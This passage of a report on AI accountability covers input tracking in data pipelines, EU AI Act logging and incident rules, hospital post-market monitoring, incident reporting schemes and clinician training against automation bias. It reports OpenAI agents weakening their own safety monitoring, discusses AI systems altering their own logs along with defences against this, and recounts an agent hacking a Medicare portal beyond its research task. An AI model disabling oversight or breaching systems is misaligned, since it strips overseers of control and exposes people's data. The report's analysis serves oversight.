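The last condition works only if the list is complete. If the network depends on an unlisted file and that file changes, the hashes will still match and the old result will look valid, even though it describes a different system.

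Data Version Control is a tool for running data and machine-learning work in stages. Each project lists the inputs to each stage, and the tool reruns a stage only if something on its list has changed. To find out how often these lists are incomplete, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined 714 public projects that use the tool. They replayed 38,083 saved changes and, for each one, compared the stages that the tool would have rerun with the stages that depended on the changed files, according to an automatic analysis of the code.

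Reusing old results avoided 83.4% of the work. But in 3.3% of the changes, and at least once in 31% of the projects, the tool would have reused a result whose code or settings had changed. The worst affected stages were those that evaluate a model, which produce the results an assessor would want to reuse. Of their reused results, 4.9% were out of date, compared with 2.8% for training stages.

Many of the unlisted changes were harmless. The researchers checked 40 cases by hand and confirmed a missing input in 36, but only 14 of the changes looked likely to alter the result. On that basis, about 1.2% of all changes would have left a result that was probably wrong.

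In January 2024, staff at the office that values homes for property tax in Cook County, Illinois, corrected one line in the script that calculates how fairly the valuations treat different properties. The script wasn't on the stage's list, so the tool would have kept the old fairness figures. The tool would have reused an outdated result after 83 of 264 changes. The office added its scripts to the lists in August 2024, and the researchers found no such problem in the next 141 changes.

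The study has limits. A stage in a data project is only a stand-in for a safety test, and most of the projects were obscure, with only 22 having five or more stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers tried to rerun 40 affected stages to see whether the output changed, but only three gave a usable comparison, and the output changed in one of them. Ten of the others failed because they needed a file or software package that the project hadn't listed, which is also a sign of poor records.

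Software can fix much of the problem by reading the code and adding the files the code uses to the list. In the replay, this method cut the share of changes with an outdated result from 3.3% to 0.4% while avoiding 81.6% of the work. The more cautious rule of rerunning everything after any unexplained change was no safer and avoided only 45.3% of the work.

Testers can also rerun a random sample of the tests whose results they meant to reuse. If they rerun a fraction *ρ* for each release, and an input missing from the lists would change the result in each of *n* releases, the chance of never noticing is (1 − *ρ*)ⁿ. With a 10% sample and ten releases, that is about 35%. Random reruns can therefore reveal that the lists of inputs are incomplete, but they are a poor substitute for fixing the lists. The certifier has to decide separately whether a certificate should remain valid after the same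 update.

### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act makes logs a legal requirement for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people identify risks and major changes, help developers monitor the system after release, and help deployers monitor it in use. Article 19 requires developers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 requires the same of deployers.

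For most systems, the Act doesn't specify which fields a record needs. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result.

Keeping logs for six months may not be enough for the X-ray reader. If it misses a small tumour, the patient may not get a diagnosis for two years, and by then the hospital could lawfully have deleted the record.

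A draft standard from CEN, one of the European standards bodies, would deal with this. Where harm could be irreversible, *AI trustworthiness framework* requires developers to provide for keeping logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. It also defines an "event" to include an expected change that doesn't happen. This is sensible because hospital B would need to know about an alert that never reaches the archive.

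The European draft builds on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which covers the technical side of logging. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the European draft relates this work to the AI Act. In June 2026, the international standard was at the final-draft stage and the European draft had just gone out for comment.

A company that follows an officially published European standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk AI had appeared by then, covering quality management. CEN's target for the logging standard is 30 May 2027. If CEN meets it, developers of stand-alone high-risk systems will have six months before their duties begin in December 2027. The X-ray reader's developer would have until August 2028.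 The standards bodies have already missed two deadlines for this set of standards, so developers would be unwise to wait for the logging standard.

### How logs fail

Gaps in a log can go unnoticed because a missing record looks the same as no activity. The simplest check is to compare the log with an independent count. If the archive received 61 chest films overnight and the log has 58 records, three are missing. Clock errors are harder to notice. If the archive's clock runs eight minutes slow, the delay in delivering the alert disappears from the sample record.

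Incompatible formats make it hard for hospitals to pool their records. One hospital may record an alert as "dismissed" where another records it as "acknowledged", and a third may record only that someone opened it. Even the four MedLog trials each adapted the format to local systems, and Noori and colleagues say that making records interchangeable will need further work and agreement.

Privacy is the strongest argument against keeping everything. A full record identifies the patient and shows what a named doctor did and when. Detailed records can also help an attacker copy the model or work out whose data trained it. MedLog allows hospitals to store references instead of the data itself, as Bern's hospital did, and to limit who can read them. But a reference is useful only while the data it refers to can still be found. Bern's hospital changed its data system in 2024, and a change like that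 could break years of references.

*Storage* is cheap for a system like the X-ray reader. At two kilobytes per record, hospital B's 20,000 films a year would need 40 megabytes. A second copy of every film, at perhaps 10 megabytes each, would need 200 gigabytes, so it makes sense for the log to store a reference to each film instead. Cost matters more when the log holds every intermediate step of a system that runs constantly. MedLog limits this cost by keeping full detail during trials and after major updates, then switching to samples and summaries. Sampling can discard a record that investigators need, so it makes sense to keep every record with a bad outcome.

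The most common failure is probably that nobody reads the records. Anyone who compared predicted with actual attendance by time of day could have found New York's evening error in the log. Noori and colleagues want each health system to name an owner for the log and define who reviews which events. Statistical monitoring can automate much of the routine review, but someone still has to decide what to do about a warning.

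Finally, the system may be able to alter its own records. An AI agent with access to an organisation's computers may have plenty of opportunity to do this, while a system that reads X-rays has little. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

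The main protection is to keep the log on a separate computer and give the system no password that would let it edit or delete anything. MedLog takes a similar approach, with software sending each message through a channel that only accepts new entries. As a second protection, each record can include the hash of the one before it, so altering record 500 creates a mismatch with record 501. An intruder could hide the change by rewriting every later record, unless the operator regularly sends the latest hash to an outside body. Paul and Nandy include evidence of tampering among their seven automatic checks for Article 12.

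None of this helps if the software writes a false entry. Hospital B should therefore take some entries from equipment that the X-ray reader doesn't control, such as the scanner's own record of when it took the film and the archive's record of when the alert arrived.

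## Monitoring in use and sharing incident reports

A log helps patients only if somebody reads it, finds a fault and gets it corrected. *Post-market monitoring* means systematically collecting and reviewing data on a product's performance after release.

Suppose the maker of hospital B's portable X-ray machines ships an update that sharpens the images. The X-ray reader never trained on films like these, and its error rate doubles. Getting from there to a correction takes six steps:

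| Step | Who must act | Where delay enters |
|---|---|---|
| Signal: the error rate looks higher | The hospital's named owner of the log | Staff check few films each month, and some diagnoses take weeks to settle |
| Verification: the rise is real, and has a likely cause | A radiologist, who rereads the films, and a technician, who looks for recent changes | Both have other work |
| Decision: carry on, restrict the software or switch it off | A manager with the authority to suspend it | Nobody agreed beforehand how many errors are too many |
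| Notice to other users | The hospital tells the developer, who tells the other nine hospitals | The developer wants a full explanation first |
| Fix | The developer or the maker of the machines | Retraining and retesting |
| Check that the fix worked | Every hospital that installs it | Staff need a fresh set of checked films |

These delays add up, so a faster signal helps little if the decision waits for a quarterly committee. Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, advise hospital administrators to set thresholds that trigger a review of cases, and to have written procedures for escalating a problem and temporarily rolling back. Hospital B can also act before anyone understands the cause, by sending every portable film straight to a radiologist. The other nine hospitals could take the same precaution, so they need the warning before the fix is ready.

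### How long it takes to notice

Staff at hospital B settle the diagnosis on 100 randomly chosen films a month and count how often the software was wrong. The error rate used to be 1% and is now 2%. They want a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time if nothing has changed, and that detects a real doubling 80% of the time. The number of checked films they need is approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

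where p₀ is the old error rate, p₁ is the new one, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the standard multipliers for 5% and 80%. For a rise from 1% to 2%, this gives about 790 films. Staff would expect 8 errors among them at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at 13.

Checking 790 films takes hospital B eight months. Ten hospitals that pooled their results could check that many in under a month. At 20,000 films a year, hospital B would take about 13,000 films in those eight months, and the software would make about 130 more errors on them than before. If the fault affected all ten hospitals, there would be about 1,300 extra errors in total before they noticed it working alone, compared with about 130 if they pooled their results. Confirming that a fix has brought the rate back from 2% to 1% takes about 990 films by the same formula, slightly more than detecting the rise.

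A random sample is a poor way to look for missed collapsed lungs, because only two in every 100 films show one. If the software's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, staff would need to check about 69 films showing a collapsed lung to detect the change, and finding that many by random sampling would take nearly three years. They could instead check every film on which a radiologist reports a collapsed lung. Hospital B has about 33 of those a month, so this would take about two months, although it would leave out any case that the radiologist missed too.

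The formula also assumes that staff test once, at the end. If they repeat the test every month, they will get more false alarms than they planned for. A cumulative-sum chart is designed for repeated checking. It keeps a running total of how far the results exceed what staff expected and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit.

Pooling works best when every hospital has the same fault, as after a bad update to the X-ray reader. In the example, the fault comes from one hospital's machines. If the error rate rises from 1% to 2% at hospital B and stays at 1% at the other nine, the pooled rate rises only to 1.1%. Detecting that rise would take about 63,000 films, or more than five years of checking at all ten hospitals, whereas hospital B could have detected the problem alone in eight months.

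So the hospitals should look at their separate results as well. But if ten tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Cutting the rate to 0.5% for each test solves that problem, but each hospital then needs 1,400 films, which take fourteen months to collect. Grouping the results by scanner and software version may be quicker, since other hospitals may have installed the same update.

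*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports a feasibility study in which researchers ran two AI products on stored chest X-rays at two NHS Trusts and compared the output with human readings at ten points over three months. Agreement was stable at one Trust and rose at the other, a difference that an average would have hidden. Rising agreement isn't always good, because it can mean that radiologists have started deferring to the software.

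### Assess-AI

The American College of Radiology launched a pooling scheme of this sort in late 2024, called Assess-AI, a national registry for monitoring imaging AI. The American College of Radiology (2026) lists twelve uses that the registry supports, including detecting collapsed lungs.

Each hospital removes identifying details from its radiologists' reports and submits them with the AI's results, patients' demographic details and data about the scans. A large language model classifies each report, for example by whether the radiologist found bleeding inside the skull. If the classification matches the AI's result, the case is *concordant*. A hospital can follow its concordance rate over time and compare it with national figures. For a discordant case, a reviewer at the hospital can view the images, the report and the AI's output together to work out whether the report or the AI was wrong.

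Coombs and colleagues give an example in which concordance dips after a scanner upgrade. The hospital filters its results by scanner and software version, links the dip to the upgrade, and discusses adjustments with its technicians and the AI vendor. This is close to what hospital B needs, but the example is hypothetical, and two of the three writers work for the College.

The registry's main weakness is that it measures concordance, not accuracy. The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs* call the language model's answer "surrogate ground truth" and acknowledge that such models can hallucinate. More seriously, a radiologist may have seen the AI's output before writing the report. If both miss a small collapsed lung, the case counts as concordant and nobody has a reason to review it.

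The concordance reports also involve some delay, because they are updated monthly, according to the *Assess AI Report User Guide*. Listed fees range from $1,500 to $12,500 depending on the organisation's size, so cost is probably not the main obstacle. An undated Radiology Business article, *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, reported that four health systems were fully live and dozens more were signing up.

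*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national survey in which only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after installing it in 2024. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) work at the Mayo Clinic, which has put 17 algorithms into its radiology practice since 2019. In *State of the AI*, they describe the increased focus on monitoring as recent and say that few others have published practical experience.

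### Reports about medical devices

Registries are used to find changes across many ordinary cases, while incident reports describe single events. In the US, medical device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would probably cause either if it happened again. They normally have 30 days to report, or five when urgent action is needed to protect public health. The reports go into a public database run by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

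*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the database for 2010 to 2023 and found 943 reports linked to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, one that identifies microbes and one that measures blood glucose, accounted for 594 of them. (The paper's text gives a higher concentration, with over 98% of reports coming from fewer than five devices, but its table doesn't support that.) These two products may have more reports because they have more users or more conscientious manufacturers, not because they are worse than others. The database doesn't include the usage figures needed to tell.

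None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and about a third had no date. Without a location, nobody can tell whether a fault is confined to one hospital. Two reports recorded deaths, but in both cases the reporter said the device wasn't responsible.

The reporting categories are also a problem, because a manufacturer has to classify each event as a malfunction, an injury or a death. When the X-ray reader misses a collapsed lung because hospital B's films differ from its training films, the hospital may not consider this a malfunction, since the software is working as designed. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices in which 16% described actual harm, but concludes that such reports can't give a reliable estimate of how often harm occurs.

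Public reports are not a dependable early warning either. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, typically about 15 months after authorisation. For 22 of the 43, the researchers found no report in the FDA database and no safety notice from any of 18 European countries, so a hospital that relied on public reports would have had no warning about them. The researchers searched by product and company name, so they may have missed some reports or notices, and a manufacturer can find a fault through its own tests.

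### Reports about automated driving

Road crashes are harder to overlook than missed diagnoses. In June 2021, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered companies to report crashes in which an automated-driving or driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Companies initially had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA extended the deadline to five days in June 2025.

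The first data covered about ten months and included 130 crashes with automated driving and 392 with driver assistance, of which 273 involved Teslas. Tesla's high count may partly reflect how it learns of crashes, since its cars send crash data to the company automatically, while some other carmakers hear about a crash only if the owner complains. The order doesn't require companies to report mileage, so the counts can't be turned into crash rates unless a company publishes its mileage, as Waymo does. Reports can also arrive late. In August 2025, NHTSA began investigating why Tesla had submitted some of them months after the crashes.

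A 2023 crash involving Cruise, a driverless car company, shows what a reporting duty can achieve and how a company can undermine it. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck the pedestrian, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and in November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software so that the cars would stay still after such a collision. The company later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports. The fix came as soon as about five weeks after the crash partly because there was video and regulators could order the cars off the road.

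### The EU's monitoring and incident rules

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Deployers may supply some of the data. Where relevant, the developer must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems.

Article 73 requires developers to report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where they happened. The time limits run from when the developer or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

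| Incident | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, such as serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer must report sooner if it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. It can send an incomplete report first and add details later. It must also investigate the incident, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might hide the cause. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the developer, and then the authorities.

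For AI in medical devices such as the X-ray reader, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Deaths and injuries fall under the EU's existing device rules, which have similar time limits. Both articles apply to high-risk systems, so they will have little practical effect before December 2027.

These rules would give hospital B limited help. A doubled error rate counts as a serious incident only once it seriously harms someone, so a hospital could know about the fault for months without having to report it under Article 73. The reports also go to the authorities, not to other hospitals. The developer must separately warn deployers, but only if it has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules.

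### The Medicare breach

When an OpenAI agent broke into a government website in June 2026, Australia had no rule setting a deadline for AI developers to report incidents. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had the task of researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

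Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The dates are in Australian time:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
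| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check of a public inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator have heard | 92 |

OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. But the agent had found a way to run instructions on the server without a password. For 83 days, Services Australia didn't know that it had to close this gap or should check whether anybody else had used it.

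According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to finish investigating and give agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The EU's rules allow incomplete first reports so that unfinished investigations don't delay reporting.

A reporting duty would have removed only part of the delay. With a 15-day limit starting on 12 August, the agency would have heard two weeks earlier, and with a two-day limit, nearly four weeks earlier. Neither limit would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach, which it found only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs. Shortening that period would have required better monitoring. The nine days between the email arriving and the prime minister's office hearing of it were the government's own delay,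 and reducing that delay requires a proper place to send such reports and somebody who recognises their importance.

A review by the Australian prime minister's department reached similar conclusions. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate" and recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting with time limits. It also finds that official procedures worked for malicious cyber attacks but weren't designed to identify a new kind of incident like this one.

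On 10 November, Australia announced that it would require AI companies to report breaches, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Australia to Mandate AI Breach Reporting, Create Regulator After OpenAI Breach* (2026). White adds in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the plans include a new regulator, risk assessments and third-party evaluation of models. Legislation is due in 2027.

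The day before, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the US, China, Google or Meta. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the agreement sets no deadlines. An alert sent after 83 days would not obviously break it. The agreement's advantage over a purely national law is that a warning could reach other countries and companies whose systems have the same weakness.

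### Why people keep quiet, and what aviation did about it

People who report incidents have more to lose than to gain. If the junior doctor at hospital B reports closing an alert by mistake, the doctor may be blamed, while patients in other hospitals get most of the benefit. The hospital may fear a lawsuit. A developer that reports every fault can look worse than a rival that reports none, as the crash and device figures show. Staff may also not realise that the software contributed to an error, and those who do report a problem may stop reporting if they never hear back.

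Aviation had the same problem. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

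The US aviation regulator, the FAA, started a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which can't punish anyone, took over the job of receiving reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member describes what happened.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the person for details.
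3. They return the part of the form with the person's name on it and remove other identifying details.
4. They alert whoever can fix an urgent hazard and add the anonymous report to a public database.

The FAA also agrees not to fine people or suspend their licences over an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, or people who have broken the rules in the previous five years.

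The system has collected more than two million reports, so people are clearly willing to use it, but it is much harder to work out how many accidents it has prevented. People choose what to report, so the database can't show how common a hazard is, and a rise in reports may only mean that more people have heard of the system. Aviation therefore also keeps compulsory accident investigation.

A similar scheme could work for hospital staff who use AI, since there are enough hospitals for a report to stay anonymous. It would work less well for the companies that build the most capable agents, because there are so few of them. Removing OpenAI's name from an account of the Medicare breach would hardly have hidden which company was involved. For these companies, compulsory reporting with penalties seems more realistic, along with confidential reporting for their employees.

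SCAI's *Methodologies For AI Safety Evaluation* proposes an AI version of the computer emergency response teams that handle software vulnerabilities. The AI team would collect and analyse reports of failures, and work with developers and deployers on corrections. The paper also recommends giving deployers a clear way to report problems to developers, who would then be responsible for redesigning the system.

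For the ten hospitals, this could be a small office independent of them and of the developer. The junior doctor could report to it that nobody had explained the outline on the screen, and the other nine hospitals could check that week whether their own night staff understood the outline.

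## Training the people who use and oversee the system

Somebody could explain the outline on the screen to the junior doctor in five minutes. But a person who works with the X-ray reader at night needs to be able to do five things:

1. Know where the software is weak, such as on portable films.
2. Notice when an output is wrong, including when the screen is blank and should show an alert.
3. Overrule the output.
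4. Report the error to somebody who can act on it.
5. Read a film without the software when it is down.

Noticing mistakes is probably the hardest, because some stay hidden. Palmieri, Declerck and colleagues (2026), in *AI literacy in healthcare organisations*, distinguish errors that staff can detect at once or soon afterwards from those that emerge months or years later. A doctor may hear about a missed collapsed lung by morning, but may have changed hospitals before anyone discovers a missed tumour. Because experience alone won't teach the doctor how often the software misses tumours, somebody has to pass on the results from the log.

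### Who needs which training

Palmieri and colleagues want training to reach IT staff, buyers, managers and board members as well as clinicians, with different content for each. At hospital B, that might look like this:

| Group | What they must be able to do | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Users: junior doctors, radiographers | The five things above | Films with planted errors, some read without the software |
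| Supervisors: the radiologist responsible for night cover | Recognise staff who accept or ignore too many alerts, coach them, and restrict use if necessary | A log from an invented bad month |
| Maintainers: archive and IT technicians | Find lost alerts, confirm the version after an update, and disconnect the software safely | A staged outage |
| Managers: buyers, department heads, the board | Question the developer's performance claims, provide enough staff, and suspend the software | A sales brochure with a misleading accuracy figure |

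The last column matters because attendance is easy to record but is weak evidence of skill. A training log like the one in the NHS chest-scan programme can show that a doctor took a course, but not that the doctor can spot a wrong output.

Palmieri and colleagues also point out that many hospital employees don't know they are using AI, for example when it is built into software that allocates beds. The hospital therefore needs a list of its AI systems before it can work out who needs training.

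### How much a second reader adds

Hospitals can accept imperfect software more easily if a person checks its output. Suppose the AI misses 10% of abnormal X-rays and the reader independently misses 10%, doing just as well on the ones the AI missed as on the others. Both will miss only 10% × 10% = 1%. If readers instead miss half of the abnormal X-rays that the AI has passed as clear, both will miss 10% × 50% = 5%. With 400 collapsed lungs a year at hospital B, that is 20 missed cases instead of 4.

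This still assumes that the reader acts on every correct alert. If the AI misses a fraction *a* of abnormal films, the reader misses a fraction *q* of those, and the reader wrongly dismisses a fraction *r* of the correct alerts, the total fraction missed is

a × q + (1 − a) × r

With *a* = 10%, *q* = 50% and *r* = 5%, the total missed is 9.5%, or 38 of the 400 cases. A reader working alone would miss 40, so by buying, installing and monitoring the software, the hospital would catch two more collapsed lungs a year.

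There are two main reasons why *q* might be high. Some films are hard for everyone, such as those with a very small collapsed lung. The other reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer. This develops easily because a reader who barely glances at the films the software passes as clear will nearly always be right. If the software catches 90% of collapsed lungs, wrongly flags 5% of other films, and 2% of all films show a collapsed lung, only about one in 470 of the films it passes as clear will show one.

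A hospital can test which reason matters more. Local validation with 139 positive films would turn up about 14 that the software missed. The hospital could mix these with ordinary films and show them to some readers with the software's "clear" result and to others without it. If readers miss half of the 14 films when they see the result and a fifth when they don't, automation bias accounts for most of the problem. With only 14 films, the margin of error on the 50% figure would be about 26 percentage points, but ten hospitals could pool 140 films and reduce it to about 8.

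### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

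Because the trial was randomised, it is good evidence that the difference in advice caused the difference in scores. It shows that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to bad advice, but it can't show that the training was useless, because every participant had received it. The trial also had no group without access to ChatGPT, so some of the gap in scores may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice.

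In a simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy below its starting level, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, so bad advice can be worse than none. The review also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar pattern in a simulation of breast imaging. Radiology residents at a more advanced stage of training were much less susceptible, although there were only 20 residents and they read written descriptions, not images. These findings are a concern for hospital B, where a junior doctor works with the X-ray reader alone at night.

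Evidence from real care is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's assistance. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets of notes, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot. But the comparison doesn't show how the doctors would have handled a seriously wrong answer.

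A different display may help people who already have training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors used ChatGPT on six cases, again with three planted errors. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's overall benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light may have made doctors think harder, but it also gave them a second opinion, and the trial can't separate the two effects. However, the *Cognitive reshaping* review reports that showing the reasons for an AI's answer does not reliably reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong answers.

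### Coaching at Penda Health

Staff can also ignore good advice. At Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. The clinics' software, AI Consult, uses an OpenAI model to check each visit as the clinician types. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks optional advice. A red alert is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

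*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly chose about half of its clinicians to use AI Consult. For the rest, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. Managers tracked the share of visits "left in red", where at least one part still had a red rating after the clinician's last change.

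At first, this share was 35–40% in both groups, so the alerts were making little difference. Penda then arranged for respected colleagues at each clinic to coach the others. It also told clinicians how they ranked on the measure and praised those who did well. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

Doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made fewer errors in both periods:

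| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after active coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The random assignment supports the claim that the whole package reduced errors, at least as they appear in clinicians' notes. It doesn't show how much the coaching contributed, because Penda coached everyone who had the tool and was also repairing the tool during the first month. Observers had found that the tool slowed down when many clinicians used it at once. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds, and Penda adjusted the instructions that determined when an alert appeared. The figures for the two periods are also imprecise, and their ranges overlap. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

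Coaching didn't work for everyone. The clinicians who left the most visits in red slipped back towards the end, which Korom and colleagues interpret as disengagement. Coaching also can't help when an alert doesn't appear. In one case from the first month, an infant with low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Red alerts were not yet reliably visible, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen them.

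Better notes did not clearly lead to healthier patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial designed to measure patients' outcomes, which began in the same network four days after this study ended. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed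 a smaller benefit.

This trial added no incentives to use the tool. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 72% of cases.

Neither study tested whether stronger coaching would have improved patients' outcomes. A trial could test this by giving every clinician the same version of the tool and randomly choosing which clinics receive coaching first.

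### Working without the software

Staff who use AI every day may lose some of the skill they need when it is unavailable. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel for adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer). AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the procedure.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which the endoscopists found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A drop that large could matter to patients. But the study was not randomised, so the season or a change in the mix of patients might explain some of the drop.

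In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
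| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise to 39.5% was statistically significant, so there was no clear sign of lasting learning or lost skill. However, everyone went through the phases in the same order over many months, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the less experienced endoscopists also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

The two studies can both be right. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients when they did the unassisted procedures, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore fade after endoscopists stop using AI. An outage at hospital B, however, would affect staff who were still used to having help. The Polish study is closer to that situation, although its design is weaker.

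Hospital B could prepare by having staff read a set of stored films without the software every few months and tracking their miss rate. No patient would lose the benefit of the AI, and a rising miss rate would give supervisors a reason to add practice. Neither study tested whether such sessions preserve skill.

### The AI Act's literacy duty

The EU's AI Act makes some training a legal duty, including for systems that are not high-risk. Article 4 originally required developers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff and others operating AI for them had a sufficient level of AI literacy (Springlex, *Article 4 AI literacy*). Palmieri and colleagues criticised the article for giving no benchmark for "sufficient".

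The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, removed that standard and did not set a clearer one. According to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), developers and deployers must still take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level. The law firm A&O Shearman (2026) describes the result as a compromise between the Council, which wanted a purely voluntary approach, and the Parliament, which wanted a more prescriptive duty.

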